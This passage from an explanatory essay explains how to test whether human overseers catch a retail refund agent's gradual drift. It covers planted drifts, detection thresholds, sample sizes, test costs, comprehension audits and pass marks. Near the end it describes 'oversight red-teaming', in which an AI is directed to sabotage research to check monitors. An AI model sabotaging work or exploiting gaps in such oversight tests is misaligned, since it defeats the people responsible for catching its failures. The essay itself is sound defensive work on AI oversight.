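Overseers should take the test during their ordinary work, while handling all their other duties. In the engine-gauge experiments, people caught the computer's misses very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, so testing overseers without those duties would overestimate how well they perform on the job.

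The test also needs stretches without drift. Otherwise an overseer who reported a failure every Monday would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate for airport officers, because the system they studied recorded only the total number of bags rejected, many of them for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. They therefore could not separate the officers' sensitivity from their readiness to report. The retailer's drift-free stretches should include some legitimate changes, such as a more generous returns policy, because an overseer has to recognise those too.

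Testing an overseer after six months of reliable operation means waiting six months, and there is no good way to shorten the wait. Showing someone a week of records every day would be quicker, but the overseer would see the drift grow seven times as fast. The retailer can instead use naturally occurring quiet periods by planting a drift for each overseer on a randomly chosen date. Each test ends that person's quiet period, so nobody can provide more than two six-month results a year.

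### What to record

For each drift, the organisation should record how long the overseer took to notice the problem, how long they then took to stop the agent, and how much harm had occurred by the time they intervened. It should also count false alarms in the stretches without drift.

Suppose the daily overpayment grows by $20 each day. The overseer notices on day 12, when the total has reached $1,560, and stops the agent on day 15, when it has reached $2,400. The last three days cost $840, more than half as much as the first twelve. If the retailer had recorded only the detection delay, it might have paid for a better dashboard when a quicker way to get approval for a stop would have helped more.

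People don't announce the moment they notice a problem and may not remember it accurately afterwards, but their first extra search in the records, first message to a colleague and command to stop are all time-stamped. These actions also help show which stage failed. An overseer who never opened the relevant records probably didn't notice the problem, while one who examined and then closed them may have misinterpreted the evidence or decided not to act.

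The results have to include every drift that nobody catches. If the retailer ends each test after 60 days, an undetected drift has a detection delay of more than 60 days.

### Turning results into a detection threshold

Tan and colleagues faced a similar problem, because in some of their scenarios nobody pressed the "Failure" button. For each scenario, they recorded whether the person had reported a failure by each of several cut-off points. A scenario without a report counted as a "no" at every cut-off, so they did not have to discard it. They then fitted a curve showing how the chance of a report rose with the size of the decline.

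For planted drifts, the curve for a two-week cut-off would be

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + βb

Here P is the chance that an overseer reports the drift within two weeks, b is the amount by which the overpayment grows each day, and α and β come from the test results. The smallest slope that people report with probability p is then

b = (ln[p / (1 − p)] − α) / β

Suppose the results give α = −2 and β = 0.2. Overseers then have a 50% chance of reporting a drift of $10 a day and a 90% chance of reporting one of about $21 a day. With no drift, they have a 12% chance of raising a false alarm within the two weeks.

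Tan and colleagues used the 50% mark, which is convenient for comparing conditions but far too low for a safety requirement. An organisation that relies on its overseers should use 90% or more. It should also state the time cut-off alongside the threshold, because people can catch gentler drifts if they have more time.

The test should also measure individuals, because a team's average threshold is a poor guide to the threshold of whoever is on duty. Tan and colleagues' model allows some people to be readier to report than others, and the differences were large. After 100 trials with the aid that started at 90%, the typical participant had a 50% threshold of about 4.6 points, while someone one standard deviation less ready to report had a threshold of about 8.3.

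### How many tests are enough?

If overseers miss a share m of all drifts, the chance that they catch every one of n independent planted drifts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests without a miss | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
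| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

An overseer who misses nothing in 30 tests could still have a true miss rate of up to nearly 10%. A single miss in the 30 raises that limit to about 15%.

These figures also assume that the planted drifts are a fair sample of the ones that matter. If 25 of the 30 were steep, the result is very weak evidence about gentle ones. Fitting a curve across all the slopes makes better use of the data than treating each slope as a separate test, and recording detection delays in days gives more information than recording only pass or fail.

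Judging individuals takes even more tests. If ten overseers each get three tests, one who misses half of all drifts still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, which took 159 to 324 threats depending on the half-year. An airport officer may see that many planted threats in six months, but an overseer of slow failures won't see that many drifts in a career. The retailer should therefore use planted drifts mainly to judge the whole arrangement, and be cautious about ranking individual overseers.

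### Guesses, fakes and costs

Overseers may guess that they are being tested. If the retailer plants one drift a month and a real one occurs every two years, 24 of every 25 drifts are planted, so an overseer who assumes a drift is a test will almost always be right. They may then respond slowly to a real one. To prevent this, the retailer can require the full response to every drift, including the stop, before anyone reveals whether it was planted.

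Buser and colleagues warn that officers who learn that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An overseer who learns that an alarm was not a test could make the same mistake, and should treat the problem as real until someone shows otherwise.

Overseers can be told that they will be tested, and they would probably find out anyway. Airport officers know that the system tests them, but not when. If the tests continue for as long as the agent runs, the extra alertness they produce becomes part of the oversight. But a short series of tests before launch measures people who expect a test, so it is a weaker guide to how they will behave a year later.

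Planted drifts may also differ from real ones. The airport results suggest that an imperfect imitation can still be useful, as long as nobody treats the score as the true detection rate. A test can also become easier with time. The officers' scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. A retailer that always planted steady rises in kettle refunds would have the same difficulty. The retailer should replay real incidents where it can and keep changing the product, the speed of the drift and its cause. When a real drift occurs, it can compare how long the overseer took to notice with the test results.

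Testing can't cover every kind of drift, because some will be kinds that nobody thought to plant. This is one reason to keep limits on what the agent can do even after its overseers pass.

Testing also has drawbacks. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list ways testing can harm standby equipment, including taking it out of service, wearing it out, introducing new defects and restoring it incorrectly. Testing an overseer in an office can cause similar problems. A real drift may begin while the overseer is looking at altered records. If someone forgets to remove those records afterwards, inflated refunds can enter the baseline and make the next real drift look normal. Whoever runs the test needs a checklist for restoring the data, alarms and permissions, and a second person should confirm the restoration.

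If each test takes the overseer away for a time d and nobody covers for them, testing too often is counterproductive. The time lost to tests is a share d/T of the total, and the time lost to hidden unfitness is about fT/2. Their sum is smallest when

T = √(2d/f)

With half a day lost per test and a rate of 0.5 a year, the best interval is 27 days. If a colleague covers during tests, the retailer can test more often, and money becomes the main limit. Suppose the agent drifts once every two years and an unfit overseer lets each drift cost an extra $20,000. Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the expected loss from about $2,130 a year to about $205, so the 11 additional tests are worth it if each costs less than $175. Replaying a log might cost that little once someone has built the tools, but a full exercise with a sandbox and several staff would not. The retailer might therefore replay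 a log monthly and run the full exercise once or twice a year.

### Can the staff explain what the agent did?

An overseer can look at the right figures at the right time and still not understand them. This is a growing problem at AI companies, where agents now write most of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for research or software that AI may have largely produced, to test whether they understand it.

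The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at such short notice that those people have no time to learn what they should already know. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

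Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but no single person has to know everything. Bodkin and colleagues expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and a good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until staff can show they understand it. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

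The sample sizes are calculated the same way as for planted drifts. If staff would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as work that people approved with little review.

This audit is still a proposal, and its value will depend on whether auditors can tell overseers who understand the agent from those who only sound as if they do. It also tests understanding, whereas a planted drift tests whether the overseer notices a change. One refunds manager might pass the audit by explaining perfectly how the agent decides a difficult claim, then miss a drift because they don't look at its payments for two months. Another might notice every rise in the total but not know what to do about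 it, because they have no idea whether the agent is following the returns policy.

Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that is closer to a planted failure. In "oversight red-teaming", an AI system is directed to sabotage the organisation's own research, and the organisation checks whether its usual oversight catches the attempt. As described, this mainly tests automated monitors, but an organisation could let the exercise run until a person has to respond.

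### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should come from the harm the organisation can tolerate, and the organisation should write it down before the tests begin.

Suppose the retailer can accept a loss of up to $5,000 from any one drift. If the overpayment grows by b dollars a day, the total overpayment after s days is bs(s + 1)/2. The deadline for each slope is when this total reaches $5,000. The table also shows when the retailer's cumulative sum chart, with its allowance of $50 and limit of $500, would signal if there were no random variation.

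| Growth in daily overpayment | Last day to stop the agent | Excess by then | Day the chart signals | Days left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 44 | $4,950 | 24 | 20 |
| $10 | 31 | $4,960 | 15 | 16 |
| $20 | 21 | $4,620 | 10 | 11 |
| $40 | 15 | $4,800 | 6 | 9 |

With a working chart, the overseers have more than a week to investigate and stop even the steepest of these drifts. The retailer should also plant some drifts with the chart switched off, because a chart can fail silently. The overseers then have to notice either the drift itself or that the chart has stopped, before the same deadline.

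A planted drift counts as a miss if the excess passes $5,000 before the agent stops, even if someone noticed it weeks earlier. To be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such drifts would exceed the limit, the retailer needs 59 tests without a miss, or 93 with only one. It should also set a limit on false alarms, based on how many its staff can investigate properly. It should check the results for the slowest drifts and the longest quiet periods separately, since a good average could hide repeated misses there.

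Few organisations will have 59 results before they launch an agent. The retailer could start by letting the agent handle so few refunds that even months of unnoticed drift would cost less than $5,000, then allow more as the overseers pass more tests. If the overseers need 40 days to stop a typical drift, the retailer can improve the oversight and test it again, or keep refunds few enough that 40 days of drift stays within the limit.
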